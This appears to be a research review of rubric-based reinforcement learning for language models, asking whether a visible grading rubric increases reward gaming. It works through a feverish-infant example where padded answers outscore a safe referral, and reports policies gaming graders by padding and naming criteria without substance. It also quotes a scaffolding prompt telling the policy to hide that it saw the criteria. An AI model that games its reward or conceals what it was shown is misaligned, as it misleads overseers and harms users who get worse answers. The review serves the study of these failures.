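# Does Showing a Model Its Grading Rubric Increase Reward Gaming?

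## Rubric rewards and who gets to see the rubric

Rubric-based reinforcement learning trains language models on tasks that have no single correct answer. A grader, usually a second language model, checks each answer against a written list of criteria, the rubric, and the points the answer earns become the reward that training tries to increase. The model being trained, called the policy, normally receives the reward but not the rubric. However, developers can put the rubric in the prompt, and a published rubric can reach the policy in other ways. A policy given the rubric may learn sooner what its developers want. It may also learn to write answers that meet the criteria but are no more useful to the reader than before, or even less useful.

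Rubrics offer a way to grade tasks that have no automatic check. A program can compare a model's final answer in mathematics with the known one, or run tests on its code, but it can't check medical advice or an essay this way. For these tasks, developers have often used learned reward models, which predict how much people would like an answer, but policies tend to find ways to exploit them. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, used rewards of this kind only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps in one stage of training, because longer exposure could lead to exploitation. A rubric splits the overall judgment into smaller ones that a person can read and dispute. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, credits this approach with making quality checkable in fields that lack an automatic test. However,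 a model still makes each of the smaller judgments, so policies can still exploit them.

### One step of training

The standard version of the method comes from *Rubrics as Rewards* by Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025). They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on about 20,000 medical questions and, separately, on about 20,000 science questions. A stronger model had written a rubric for each question from a reference answer. The medical rubrics average 7.5 criteria each. Each criterion has a label that sets its weight: 1.0 for essential, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional, and 0.9 for a pitfall, meaning an error to avoid.

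A training step begins when the policy receives a question and produces 16 answers to it, which differ because the sampling is random. The grader, GPT-4o-mini in this case, then takes each answer together with the question and the rubric, and returns a yes or a no for every criterion. A formula turns these verdicts into a single number. In its usual form it is:

reward = (points for criteria met − points for penalties incurred) ÷ (all positive points available)

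Results below 0 count as 0. The division makes rewards comparable between a question with five criteria and one with twenty. In a slight variant, Gunjal and colleagues phrase each pitfall positively ("the response avoids misinformation"), so an answer earns points for avoiding the error, and they divide by the sum of all the weights. They also tried giving the grader the whole rubric and asking for one rating from 1 to 10. That version did best in their tests. On HealthBench, a public set of clinical conversations with physician-written criteria, it achieved a relative gain of up to 31 percent over a grader with no rubric.

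The last part of the step changes the policy. The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which compares each answer with the others that the policy gave to the same question. If the answers in the group have rewards r₁, r₂ and so on, then the advantage of answer i, as Guo and colleagues define it, is:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) ÷ (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

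The update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage. To keep training stable, the method caps how much a single update can gain from changing an answer's probability and penalizes the policy for drifting far from a reference copy of itself. Because the advantage depends only on how an answer's reward compares with others in its group, a group in which every answer earns the same reward provides no learning signal, however good or bad the answers are.

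### A worked example: the feverish infant

Suppose a parent writes, "My baby is ten weeks old and her temperature is 38.6°C. What should I do?" NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for the health service in England, places children under three months with a temperature of 38°C or higher in its high-risk group for serious illness. Patient.info's *ill and feverish child* advises that a paediatrician in an emergency department should review a baby of this age whose parent reports a fever, even if the temperature is normal on arrival. NICE's *Information for the public* lists signs of dehydration for parents and warns against sponging feverish children or dressing them too lightly or too warmly.

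A rubric built from this advice might have four positive criteria, worth 12 points in total, and one penalty. Here is an invented rubric of this kind applied to two invented answers.

| Criterion | Points | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the parent to have the baby seen urgently, in person | +5 | yes | yes |
| Explains that 38°C or more under three months means high risk | +3 | yes | yes |
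| Names signs of dehydration | +2 | no | yes |
| Advises against sponging and against under- or overdressing | +2 | no | yes |
| Suggests waiting at home before seeking care | −3 | no | yes |
| Reward | | 8 ÷ 12 = 0.67 | (12 − 3) ÷ 12 = 0.75 |

The short answer runs to two sentences. It tells the parent to go to an emergency department now, and explains that a fever at this age puts a baby at high risk. The long answer opens with the common causes of fever, suggests checking the temperature again in a few hours, works through dehydration, clothing and sponging, and reaches the urgent referral in its eleventh paragraph. A grader that takes the criteria one at a time credits the referral wherever it stands. The long answer pays for its bad advice about waiting and still comes out ahead, because the minor criteria more than cover the fine. (Under the positive phrasing of Gunjal and colleagues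 the order is the same, 0.73 against 0.80, and an empty reply would collect 0.20 for having avoided the pitfall.)

Two more answers make a group of four. One is the short answer with two sentences added at the end, the first on signs of dehydration to watch for on the way and the second on not sponging the baby or dressing her too lightly or too warmly. It earns all 12 points and a reward of 1.0. The other is a guess that the baby has a mild virus, with the signs of dehydration and a suggestion to wait until morning. It totals −1 and gets a reward of 0. The four rewards have a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.37. The advantages are +1.07 for the extended short answer, +0.39 for the long one, +0.17 for the original short one and −1.63 for the guess about a virus. So training pushes the policy toward the long answer more than twice as hard as toward the original short answer, although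 most doctors would surely rather the parent read the short one.

Real rubric rewards can behave in much the same way. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), researchers edited an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured how the reward changed. On a 100-point scale, naming an extra item without analyzing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the critical recommendation lowered it by 0.9.

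### When a higher score counts as gaming

Intended quality means how well an answer serves the purpose behind the rubric, which here is to get a sick baby examined quickly. Reward gaming means raising the rubric reward without raising intended quality. Moving from the short answer to the long one is gaming because it raises the reward but leaves the parent worse off.

The extended short answer shows why writing to the criteria is not gaming in itself. Its two extra sentences might be there only because they earn points, but they also help the parent, and they come after the referral. Both this answer and the long one are criterion-targeted, meaning that their text aims at listed criteria. The reward can't be relied on to distinguish them. Without its remark about waiting, the long answer would also score 1.0, with the referral still in the eleventh paragraph. Someone has to judge the answers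 by a standard other than the rubric to tell them apart.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways reward can diverge from quality. The grader can be wrong, as it would be if it accepted "keep an eye on her fluids" as naming the signs of dehydration. Or the grader can apply the rubric correctly when the rubric leaves something out, as the infant rubric leaves out where in the answer the referral appears. A better grader helps only with the first problem. The paper found that even with a strong grader in training, judges who had the rubric preferred the trained policy's answers, while judges without it preferred the untrained model's.

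*Rubric Dropout* (2026) measures gaming as the gap between the training grader's score and that of a stronger grader from another model family. Both graders apply the same rubric, so the measure catches the training grader's errors but misses the rubric's omissions. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models the grader's score as true quality plus bias plus noise, and counts training as hacking when it increases the bias term. The biases it lists, such as favoring long or flattering answers, are also faults of the grader.

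Definitions also differ on how far the true reward must fall before a case counts as hacking. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal account in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a stand-in reward unhackable if raising it can never lower the true reward, and they proved that, across all possible randomized policies, this holds only when one of the two rewards is constant. We therefore can't expect a rubric that no policy could game. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) is stricter and counts hacking only when the true reward falls below that of the policy from which training started. In one run by Mahmoud and colleagues with a weak grader, the policy's score on an outside benchmark peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, but was still above its starting point. This counts as hacking under the broader definition but not the stricter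 one. The broader definition is more useful here, because a visible rubric could plausibly make a policy better overall and still leave it worse than it might have been.

### Hidden, in-prompt and published rubrics

A policy sees a rubric if the rubric's text is in its input. With a hidden rubric, the grader has this text but the policy does not. This is the usual setup, and Gunjal and colleagues, Mahmoud and colleagues, and the standard method in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* all trained policies this way.

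Hiding the rubric does not prevent gaming. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on clinical questions, using the standard weighted sum of rubric criteria as the reward. The model's score on the kind of criteria used in training rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while its score on separate physician-written criteria, not used in training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Given the test prompt "My baby has a fever," it replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which requires that the emergency referral not be so wordy or indirect that it distracts the user from seeking care. A second policy trained on much the same requirements but earned points only when it met every requirement in a group. It replied with 5,277 characters and met both criteria. Neither policy had read a rubric, so rewards alone can steer a policy toward padding.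 The remaining question is whether a visible rubric makes the problem worse.

An in-prompt rubric is part of the text that the policy reads before it answers. For example, in *Health-SCORE*, Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2026) condensed physicians' case-by-case criteria into 29 reusable ones, such as staying faithful to the available evidence. For each question, a model picks the relevant criteria, which then go to the grader and into the policy's prompt. *Health-SCORE* acknowledges the risk that policies will exploit "rubric-visible features", for instance by using stock phrases and excessive disclaimers.

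It is hard to know how much of a published rubric reaches a given policy. Gunjal and colleagues released their medical and science rubrics for anyone to use, and such text can end up in the training data of later models. Developers who have read the criteria can also have them in mind when they write training examples or choose between versions of a model. Nobody can withdraw a public rubric as easily as a developer can delete one from a prompt.

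It also matters when the model sees the rubric. Yang and colleagues put criteria in the prompt both during training and during use. They also tried showing criteria only during use, to GPT-5 and other models that had not trained on them. A rubric shown only during use can shape the current answer, but it doesn't change the policy's weights, so no habit forms. When the rubric is shown only during training, as in rubric scaffolding, the policy practices with the criteria and later has to answer without them. Whatever it learned, good or bad, then affects how it answers every question.

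The effect of showing a rubric also depends on whether it is fixed or written for a single question. A fixed rubric applies the same criteria to every question, so reading it is a bit like reading general advice on how to write a good answer, but a rubric for a single question can contain the answer. One medical question in the set by Gunjal and colleagues asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65 kg patient with severe acidosis over the first four hours, and its rubric requires a recommendation of about 150 mEq. A policy with that rubric in its prompt can score well by copying the dose, but it won't have such a rubric when it is asked about a new patient. General criteria avoid this problem, but Gunjal and colleagues found that a fixed generic list made a poorer training reward than rubrics for each question because it missed what particular questions required. Including irrelevant criteria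 in the prompt can also lower a model's score. On one set of health conversations, GPT-5 scored 0.486 with all 29 of the *Health-SCORE* criteria in its prompt and 0.597 with only the relevant ones.

### What a fair test would need

A test of whether seeing the rubric increases gaming would start with two copies of the same model. Both would train for the same number of steps on the same questions, with the same rubrics, grader, scoring formula, update rule and number of sampled answers. One copy's prompt would contain only the question, and the other's would also contain the rubric. The grader would see the rubric in both runs.

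It is important to hold everything else fixed because the obvious explanation for a change in quality is often wrong. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the policy's answers had grown to four times their original length, so length seemed the likely cause. Halving the response limit barely changed the score on the physicians' criteria, from 26.0 to 27.1. Having the grader score the same criteria as a whole, instead of adding them up one by one, raised it to 36.7.

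Adding a rubric to the prompt also makes the prompt longer and indicates that the answer will be checked. A third training run, with general or irrelevant criteria of similar length, would help show whether the rubric's content matters. Each trained policy should also answer the test questions both with and without the rubric in its prompt, to distinguish gaming learned in training from simply following the listed criteria.

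If seeing the rubric helps a policy learn faster, it will have optimized the reward further than a policy trained without the rubric for the same number of steps, and it may show more gaming for that reason alone. In one set of runs in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, quality on the physicians' criteria dropped from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 of 300 steps, so a modest difference in learning speed could look like a large difference in the tendency to game the reward. Researchers should therefore compare the two policies' answer quality at equal reward as well as after equal training.

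They also need a measure of quality that does not come from the rubric, and a single substitute judge is not enough. For the science questions in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, one judge without a rubric preferred the trained policy in 262 of 300 pairs, while a judge from another model family preferred the untrained model about 90 percent of the time. The first judge appears to have favored complete answers, and the second focused ones. Results also depend on whether the judge is related to the training grader. On the medical answers, a judge from the grader's model family recorded a loss of 8.2 points on the physicians' criteria, while an unrelated judge recorded a loss of 28.1. Several unrelated judges would be better, ideally with human experts reading at least a sample of the answers.

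A test written by experts can still be only partly independent of the training rubric. Yang and colleagues followed good practice by evaluating their policies on physicians' criteria for each conversation rather than on their own 29. But they had distilled the 29 from HealthBench, and two of their three test sets also come from HealthBench, so a policy that learned to satisfy the 29 would have an advantage on those two sets. The third set, a Chinese benchmark with its own criteria for safety and effectiveness, is a more independent test.

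## How a visible rubric speeds up learning

The argument for showing a policy its rubric starts from a limit of GRPO, which compares answers the policy has given and so can reinforce only what at least one of them contains. In the example of the feverish infant, suppose no answer in a group explains why a fever in an infant under three months means high risk. Then no answer earns the 3 points for that explanation, and the criterion doesn't affect how the answers rank. The policy may still learn something about dehydration or clothing from this group, but nothing about the explanation. Researchers call this the exploration problem.

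### How often a criterion turns up

If each answer has a probability p of meeting a criterion, and the policy gives G answers, the chance that at least one of them meets it is:

1 − (1 − p)^G

If a policy meets a criterion 1 percent of the time, a group of eight answers has about an 8 percent chance of including at least one that meets it, so more than nine groups in ten carry no information about the criterion. If seeing the rubric raises the policy's rate to 50 percent, that chance rises to 99.6 percent. At the 1 percent rate, even if the policy answers a question eight times in each of five passes through the data, there is a 67 percent chance that none of the 40 answers meets the criterion.

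A group in which every answer meets the criterion is just as uninformative. *AutoScaffold* (2026), a paper on choosing hints for reinforcement learning, therefore also subtracts p^G, the probability that all G answers meet it. The result peaks at 99.2 percent when p is 50 percent and falls to about 8 percent when p is 99 percent. Because a hint can help too much, *AutoScaffold* recommends hints that make success possible but leave part of the problem for the policy to solve, such as a strategy or part of a solution.

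Most evidence on how much this matters comes from tasks where an answer is either right or wrong. *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models on 64,000 prompts with eight samples each, and many prompts produced no correct answer for long stretches of training. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found that models performed worse when a larger share of their sample groups contained only wrong answers (r = −0.86), although weaker models would fail more often in any case.

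Rubrics make sparse reward less of a problem because they give partial credit. *Reward and Guidance through Rubrics* (2025) found that they provided a useful signal where a sparser reward gave most groups of answers nothing to learn from. However, a policy can still miss an individual criterion every time. In one example from *RISE-RL* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026), all eight of an untrained model's answers left out a disclaimer about medical advice and a suggestion to see an obstetrician before traveling. After 300 steps of training with a hidden rubric, five of eight answers still failed a criterion that required both. When the training method showed the policy some of the criteria it kept missing, all eight answers passed.

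### Stating the scoring rules throughout training

The simplest way to apply the idea is to put the scoring rules in every training prompt. In *A Simple "Motivation" Can Enhance Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Reasoning Models*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) tried this on logic puzzles in which some characters always tell the truth and others always lie. They told the policy in the prompt that a correct answer earns 2 points, a readable but wrong one loses 1.5 and an unreadable one loses 2, with another point gained or lost for the format. They then tested the policies without these rules in the prompt.

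All six models solved more puzzles when trained with the rules visible than with the rules hidden, and their accuracy generally rose faster. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 63 percent with the rules visible and 51 percent with them hidden. A model twice its size solved 83 percent with the rules visible and 72 percent with them hidden. The puzzles have exact answers, so a model could not raise its test score by pleasing a grader.

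The arithmetic above does not easily explain these gains. The rules specify the reward for a correct answer but not how to find one, and an untrained model did no better with them than without them. Zhang and colleagues found larger gains when the stated rules matched the actual reward more closely, which suggests that the content of the rules matters, not just the extra text. It is still unclear how the rules help.

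### Rubric scaffolding

*Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* (Zhou, Li et al., 2025) applied the idea to open-ended tasks with a method called Rubric-Scaffolded Reinforcement Learning, or RuscaRL. The term "scaffolding" comes from education, where it means support that a teacher withdraws as the learner improves. RuscaRL lists rubric criteria in the prompt as points to include and points to avoid. The prompt also tells the policy not to reveal that it has seen the criteria, since this "would be considered cheating."

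The method varies how many criteria each answer gets to see. For answer i in a group of G, the share of the rubric in the prompt is:

(G − i) ÷ (G − 1) × 1 ÷ (1 + e^(α(t − t₀)))

The first part varies how much of the rubric the prompt includes for each answer in a group. With eight answers and seven criteria, the prompt includes all seven criteria for the first answer, a random six for the second, and so on down to none for the eighth. Each criterion is therefore shown for half of the answers on average. If the policy meets a criterion 50 percent of the time when that criterion is shown and 1 percent of the time otherwise, about 92 percent of groups contain at least one answer that meets it. The answers also differ more from one another, which gives GRPO more to compare.

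The second part withdraws the rubric as training proceeds. The fraction of training completed is t, the point at which half of the help is gone is t₀, and α sets how abruptly the help ends. With the standard settings of t₀ = 0.2 and α = 125, the policy gets 92 percent of the full help when 18 percent of training is complete, and 8 percent when 22 percent is complete. In the medical experiments, which ran for about 350 steps, the rubric mostly disappeared between steps 63 and 77. Most of RuscaRL is therefore ordinary training with a hidden rubric, after some early help.

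The policy also has to learn to produce such answers without the rubric. GRPO's update depends on how the current policy's probability for each token in an answer compares with the probability when the answer was generated. RuscaRL calculates both probabilities as if the prompt had contained only the question. Training then pushes the policy to give rubric-assisted answers when it sees only the question, much as if it were imitating a teacher that could see the rubric.

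The improvement depends on this detail. With it, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 56.4 on 500 HealthBench conversations kept out of training, compared with 52.0 when the rubric was hidden altogether. Zhou and colleagues also tried two alternatives, and both did worse than hiding the rubric. The model scored 44.8 with the statistically correct calculation, which includes the rubric when calculating the answer's original probability, and 45.7 with the rubric included in both probabilities.

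### Scores and ablations

Zhou and colleagues trained 12 models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 3 to 32 billion parameters. Qwen3-32B graded answers during the medical training, and GPT-4.1 graded the HealthBench test. All 12 models improved on HealthBench, and the best rose from 46.9 to 61.1, slightly above OpenAI's o3 at 59.8.

Most of these gains come from the rubric reward, and scaffolding adds a smaller amount. Training with a hidden rubric raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score by 28.6 points, from 23.4 to 52.0, and scaffolding added another 4.4, for a total of 56.4. Two methods that encourage exploration without showing the rubric scored 51.3 and 53.6. A policy that had the whole rubric in its prompt throughout training, as in the puzzle experiment, reached only 36.8.

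Scaffolding helped less when the model had first practiced on answers written by GPT-4.1. The model then scored 56.9 with scaffolding and 55.5 without it, while the version without instruction training did worse with scaffolding, scoring 35.4 rather than 36.5. Zhou and colleagues suggest that good example answers and a visible rubric have partly the same effect, because both help a model find better answers early on. The choice of training grader mattered more than scaffolding did, as switching to a faster grader cut RuscaRL's score from 56.4 to 48.9.

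In ablations, which change one part of a method at a time, varying how much of the rubric each answer in a group got worked better than showing the full rubric for all eight answers, for four or for none. Withdrawing the rubric abruptly worked better than withdrawing it slowly or not at all. Zhou and colleagues attribute the weaker results to policies fitting themselves to the criteria in the prompt and neglecting the user's actual request. They tuned the schedule using HealthBench and set t₀ between 0.1 and 0.3 depending on the model, while the hidden-rubric baseline has no schedule to tune. But RuscaRL stayed ahead of that baseline across a wide range of settings, so tuning probably does not explain the whole difference.

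RuscaRL's scaffolded policy also moved further from the original model. On 321 test answers, it was on average more than twice as likely as the original model to produce each token (a word or piece of a word), compared with 45 answers for the hidden-rubric policy. The average likelihood ratios were 5,425 and 1.75, but a single answer accounts for nearly all of the larger figure. A high ratio doesn't guarantee a better answer, since the answer with the second-highest ratio scored no higher than the original model's.

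### Two later comparisons

Other researchers have not reproduced the advantage over hidden-rubric training. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* included RuscaRL among its baselines and trained each method three times. With Qwen3-4B, RuscaRL averaged 45.2 across seven benchmarks and hidden-rubric training averaged 45.6. With a model twice the size, the averages were 49.8 for RuscaRL and 50.4 for hidden-rubric training. These differences are small enough to count as ties.

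In Hou and colleagues' runs on Qwen3-4B, RuscaRL averaged 48.2 across eight benchmarks, barely above the untrained model's 47.2, while hidden-rubric training reached 56.2. In the two runs they examined in detail, the reward was high while the rubric was in the prompt and collapsed when the rubric was removed at around step 100. The reward then recovered slowly, but after 500 steps it was still below its starting level. The policies had not learned to meet the criteria without seeing them.

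This comparison is not entirely fair to RuscaRL. Hou and colleagues were proposing a rival method, and they applied a small penalty for drifting from the original model in their RuscaRL runs but not in their hidden-rubric runs. Such penalties slow learning. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a penalty five times as strong reduced a hidden-rubric policy's rubric score from 32.1 to 28.8. The smaller penalty seems unlikely to explain the 8-point gap, but nobody has tested this directly. The two comparisons at least show that the benefit of scaffolding depends heavily on training details.

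### Showing only the criteria the policy misses

Hou and colleagues' method, RISE-RL, uses the rubric more sparingly. The policy first gives eight answers without help. RISE-RL then picks up to five criteria, favoring heavily weighted ones that many of the answers missed, and adds them to the prompt for eight more answers. The policy learns from an assisted answer only if it scores higher on the full rubric than the average of the unassisted ones. RISE-RL keeps the assisted answers out of the GRPO group so that they don't distort the comparison among the unassisted ones, and it stops adding criteria to the prompt after the early part of training.

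RISE-RL scored higher than training with a hidden rubric, by an average of 1.3 points for Qwen3-4B and 3.3 for Qwen3-14B. Each assisted step took 6.9 minutes instead of 3.7, so Hou and colleagues also compared the methods on writing tasks at about equal training time. RISE-RL scored 59.4 after 21.5 hours, and hidden-rubric training scored 58.2 after 21.1 hours. Extending the hidden-rubric run to 24.8 hours did not close the gap, as its score was then 57.2. This suggests that the assisted policy had learned something that the other would not have learned soon.

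The selection appears to matter a great deal. On the science benchmarks, RISE-RL averaged 63.1 and hidden-rubric training 61.1. Three variants scored lower than both: showing five random criteria (59.5), showing the five criteria with the most weight (60.5), and learning from all assisted answers, good or bad (60.4). These numbers are fairly noisy, though. Hou and colleagues tested each trained model three times but do not report repeated training runs, and one of the two science benchmarks, GPQA-Diamond, has only 198 questions. When *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* repeated a comparison of two other methods on that benchmark with three random seeds, the differences were −3.5, −5.6 and +6.6.

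Brief help also scored best in the timing results. On health tasks with the 14B model, the average was 70.9 with no help, 73.1 when help stopped at step 60, and 71.1 when it never stopped. On HealthBench alone, permanent help scored lower than no help (56.0 compared with 57.9).

Several other methods also limit the help they give. *Scaf-GRPO* (2025) adds a hint to the prompt only when the model has failed a hard problem. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) first makes a full pass through the data without hints, then reveals the first part of a reference solution only for problems where every attempt failed. It accepts a hinted answer only if it beats all the unhinted ones. *Rubrics Beyond Evaluation* (2026) tracks which abilities the policy lacks across many questions to decide when to give or withdraw guidance.

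### Whether better scores meant better answers

The table compares hidden-rubric training with RuscaRL on several kinds of test. None of the tests gave the policy the rubric.

| Study and model | Test | Untrained | Rubric hidden | RuscaRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | HealthBench, 500 conversations | 23.4 | 52.0 | 56.4 |
| | LLMEval-Med, open clinical questions | 48.0 | 56.5 | 65.3 |
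| | MedQA, multiple choice | 61.8 | 62.3 | 63.5 |
| | IFEval, instructions that a program can check | 71.0 | 75.1 | 75.3 |
| Hou and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | Average of eight benchmarks | 47.2 | 56.2 | 48.2 |
| Hou and colleagues, Qwen3-14B | Average of eight benchmarks | 57.1 | 67.2 | 58.9 |
| *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, Qwen3-4B | HealthBench, criteria for each conversation | 26.6 | 32.1 | 32.1 |
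| | HealthBench, physicians' criteria not used in training | 54.1 | 26.0 | 26.7 |

In Zhou and colleagues' results, scaffolding produced clear gains on tests that a model grades against a checklist, but added about a point or less on tests where the answer is fixed or a program can check it. HealthBench uses the same kind of rubric as the training, so it could reward the same omissions even with a different grader. The gain on LLMEval-Med is more convincing because experts wrote its checklists separately, though it still rewards covering the listed points.

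One result on a benchmark with fixed answers does favor a visible rubric. The version of Qwen2.5-7B without instruction training scored 55.3 on MedQA before this training. Training with a hidden rubric lowered the score to 48.2, while RuscaRL raised it to 58.2 and showing the whole rubric throughout raised it to 60.3. Perhaps a model that can read the criteria can meet them with fewer unrelated changes, but Zhou and colleagues do not investigate the cause, and the pattern was different for the instruction-trained version.

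Zhou and colleagues also argue that scaffolding extends the limits of what a policy can do. They sampled up to 2,048 answers per question and kept the best, and RuscaRL's best answers beat those of both the original model and the hidden-rubric policy. But Qwen3-32B, the grader used in training, also scored these answers. Picking the highest of its 2,048 scores is likely to select answers it overrated as well as the policy's best work.

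The physicians' criteria in the last row of the table provide the most direct check for gaming. RuscaRL's score fell about as much as the hidden-rubric policy's, and its answers were about as long. RuscaRL scored 0.7 points higher, a difference well within the variation between training runs. In this experiment, showing the model the rubric early in training neither worsened nor prevented the damage from training on rubric rewards.

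To test robustness to poor rubrics, Zhou and colleagues also deleted half of the criteria at random before training and then tested the policies on HealthBench as usual. The scaffolded policy lost 8.3 points and the hidden-rubric policy lost 8.8. The scaffolded policy should have lost more if seeing a rubric makes a policy neglect whatever the rubric leaves out.

Both tests used policies that were shown the rubric for only about the first fifth of training. Longer exposure lowered scores in several experiments. For example, a policy with the whole rubric in its prompt throughout training reached only 36.8 on HealthBench. A policy that games its rubric should score well on that kind of rubric, so the low score looks more like dependence on criteria that were missing from the test prompt. The scores can't show whether the policy also learned to game the criteria when they are in its prompt.

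## How a visible rubric produces answers aimed at the criteria

Putting the rubric in the prompt changes which answer earns the most reward, even when the grader and the scoring formula stay the same. A policy that can read the rubric only has to satisfy that rubric. Without it, the policy has to write answers that would score well under any rubric the question might reasonably come with, which favors covering whatever a good answer needs.

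*Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) hides the rubric deliberately, to separate what the policy must learn to produce from what the judge can check.

### The visible and hidden objectives

Let S(y, R) be the score of answer y under rubric R. With the rubric visible, the best answer is the one that maximizes S(y, R). With the rubric hidden, the best answer is the one that maximizes the average of S(y, R) over all the rubrics the prompt might have, with likelier rubrics counting for more. The highest average scores that a policy can reach are therefore:

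visible: E[ max over y of S(y, R) ]

hidden: max over y of E[ S(y, R) ]

Here E means the average over rubrics. For a perfect optimizer, the average reward with a visible rubric is never lower than with a hidden one, because the policy could always ignore the rubric and give the same answer as before. The reward can rise even if the answers don't get better, so a rise after disclosure is weak evidence of higher quality.

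*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes rubric exploitation as overfitting to a point estimate. A rubric is a single guess at what matters, and a policy that optimizes it hard enough also learns to exploit what the rubric leaves out.

A hidden rubric only has this broadening effect while the policy remains uncertain about it. If training repeats the same question with the same rubric, the rewards gradually reveal the criteria. *Rubric Dropout* preserves some of the uncertainty by removing a random subset of the criteria at every step, but it can only choose among criteria that someone has already written. *RubricArmor* (2026) points out that such methods don't repair defects in the rubric, and instead tries to fix the rubric before training starts.

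### Ten aspects, three criteria and room for six

Suppose a question has ten equally valuable aspects, and an answer has room for six. The rubric's author picks three of the ten at random as criteria. A policy that knows all ten aspects but not the rubric can do no better than cover any six. Each criterion has a 60 percent chance of being covered, so the expected score is 60 percent. The actual score varies with the author's picks. The answer meets all three criteria one time in six, and none of them one time in thirty.

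A policy that can read the rubric can score 100 percent by covering only the three listed aspects. This answer scores 40 points higher than the broader one but covers half as many aspects. A second rubric would expose the problem, because if another expert independently picked three of the ten aspects, the narrow answer would score 30 percent on average and the broader one would still score 60 percent. A coding model that can read its tests can take a similar shortcut.

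But the policy could also score 100 percent by covering the three listed aspects and using the remaining room for three more. GRPO gives two answers with the same reward the same advantage, so the rubric reward doesn't favor either one. Which kind of answer the policy learns to give then depends on its existing tendencies and on other pressures, such as a penalty for long answers.

The result changes if the policy can't tell the ten valuable aspects from ninety worthless ones. Without the rubric, it picks six of the hundred at random, so its expected score is 6 percent and it covers 0.6 valuable aspects on average. With the rubric, it scores 100 percent and covers at least three valuable ones.

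| What the policy knows | Rubric | Aspects covered | Expected score | Valuable aspects covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten valuable aspects | Hidden | Six | 60% | 6 |
| | Visible, stops at the criteria | Three | 100% | 3 |
| | Visible, uses all the room | Six | 100% | 6 |
| Can't tell the ten from ninety others | Hidden | Six | 6% | 0.6 |
| | Visible, stops at the criteria | Three | 100% | 3 |
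| | Visible, uses all the room | Six | 100% | 3.2 |

For the cases in between, let m be the number of aspects an answer has room for, k the number of criteria, and q the share of the policy's own choices that are valuable. A policy without the rubric covers mq valuable aspects on average, and a policy that stops at the criteria covers k. Showing the rubric therefore helps if k is greater than mq, which in this example means that fewer than half of the policy's own choices are valuable. The economist Edward Lazear found a similar dividing line for school exams.

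If the policy fills all the available space, it covers about k + (m − k)q valuable aspects, which is at least mq. In this model, a visible rubric lowers quality only when the policy stops after covering the listed criteria.

### What decides which case applies

How much a visible rubric helps a model depends on how much the model already knows about what a good answer needs. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (Skalnes, Price et al., 2026) contrasts two medical criteria. One asks for guidance on the acetaminophen dose for a user who weighs 50 kg, and the other asks for all relevant clinical facts. The first states exactly what to include, while the second is useful only to a model that already knows the facts. A specific rubric therefore helps most when the model is weak or the subject is unfamiliar to it.

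Researchers can measure the effect of a visible rubric on each criterion by sampling answers with and without the rubric in the prompt. *Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) uses this comparison to diagnose what a policy can do. If the policy meets a criterion only when the rubric is visible, it had the ability but did not identify the criterion as necessary. If it fails either way, disclosure alone won't help. If it succeeds either way, disclosure can't help with that criterion and can only draw attention away from others.

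The length limit also matters. With no limit, a policy that can't see the rubric scores best by covering all ten aspects, plus any of the other ninety that might count. Hiding the rubric therefore encourages padding, which is consistent with the long answers that hidden-rubric training produced in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. A visible rubric removes this reason to pad. In the feverish infant example, a policy that can see the rubric could leave out the common causes of fever, which earn nothing, and write something like the extended short answer.

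So showing the rubric may replace one kind of gaming with another, with fewer answers that include everything and more that leave out whatever the rubric omits. Length penalties could make these omissions more common. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, answers longer than 4,096 tokens lost reward, and the penalty rose to half of the maximum reward at the 8,192-token limit. A penalty like this creates an incentive to stop writing once the answer meets every criterion in the prompt.

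An answer can earn reward merely by naming the right thing, as the edited clinical answers in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* showed. The ten-aspect example also leaves this out, because it assumes that an answer which meets a criterion provides the value behind it. The same test covered 300 answers in each of three other fields. In medicine, naming an item earned 32 percent as much reward as adding real substance that no criterion had asked for. The figure was 13 percent in general dialogue, and naming an item earned no detectable reward in writing or science. It left the reward unchanged in 195 of the 300 science answers, compared with 37 of the medical ones.

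A visible rubric lists exactly which items to name, so showing it to the policy is probably riskier with rubrics like the medical ones. Science criteria are harder to satisfy by naming items because they tend to require steps such as deriving a threshold energy, but they can still reveal part of the solution.

### Experiments that vary what the model sees

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* comes closest to a direct test by comparing hidden-rubric training with RuscaRL. The two methods did about equally badly on the physicians' criteria. The three hidden-rubric runs scored 24.3, 25.1 and 28.4, and the three RuscaRL runs scored 24.6, 25.8 and 29.5. A second judge, from the same model family as the training grader, gave both methods much higher but nearly equal scores (69.8 and 69.5).

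Both methods used the same reward formula and length penalty and trained for 300 steps with 512 answers per step, so the comparison controls for these factors. The scaffolded runs had a higher prompt length limit to make room for the criteria.

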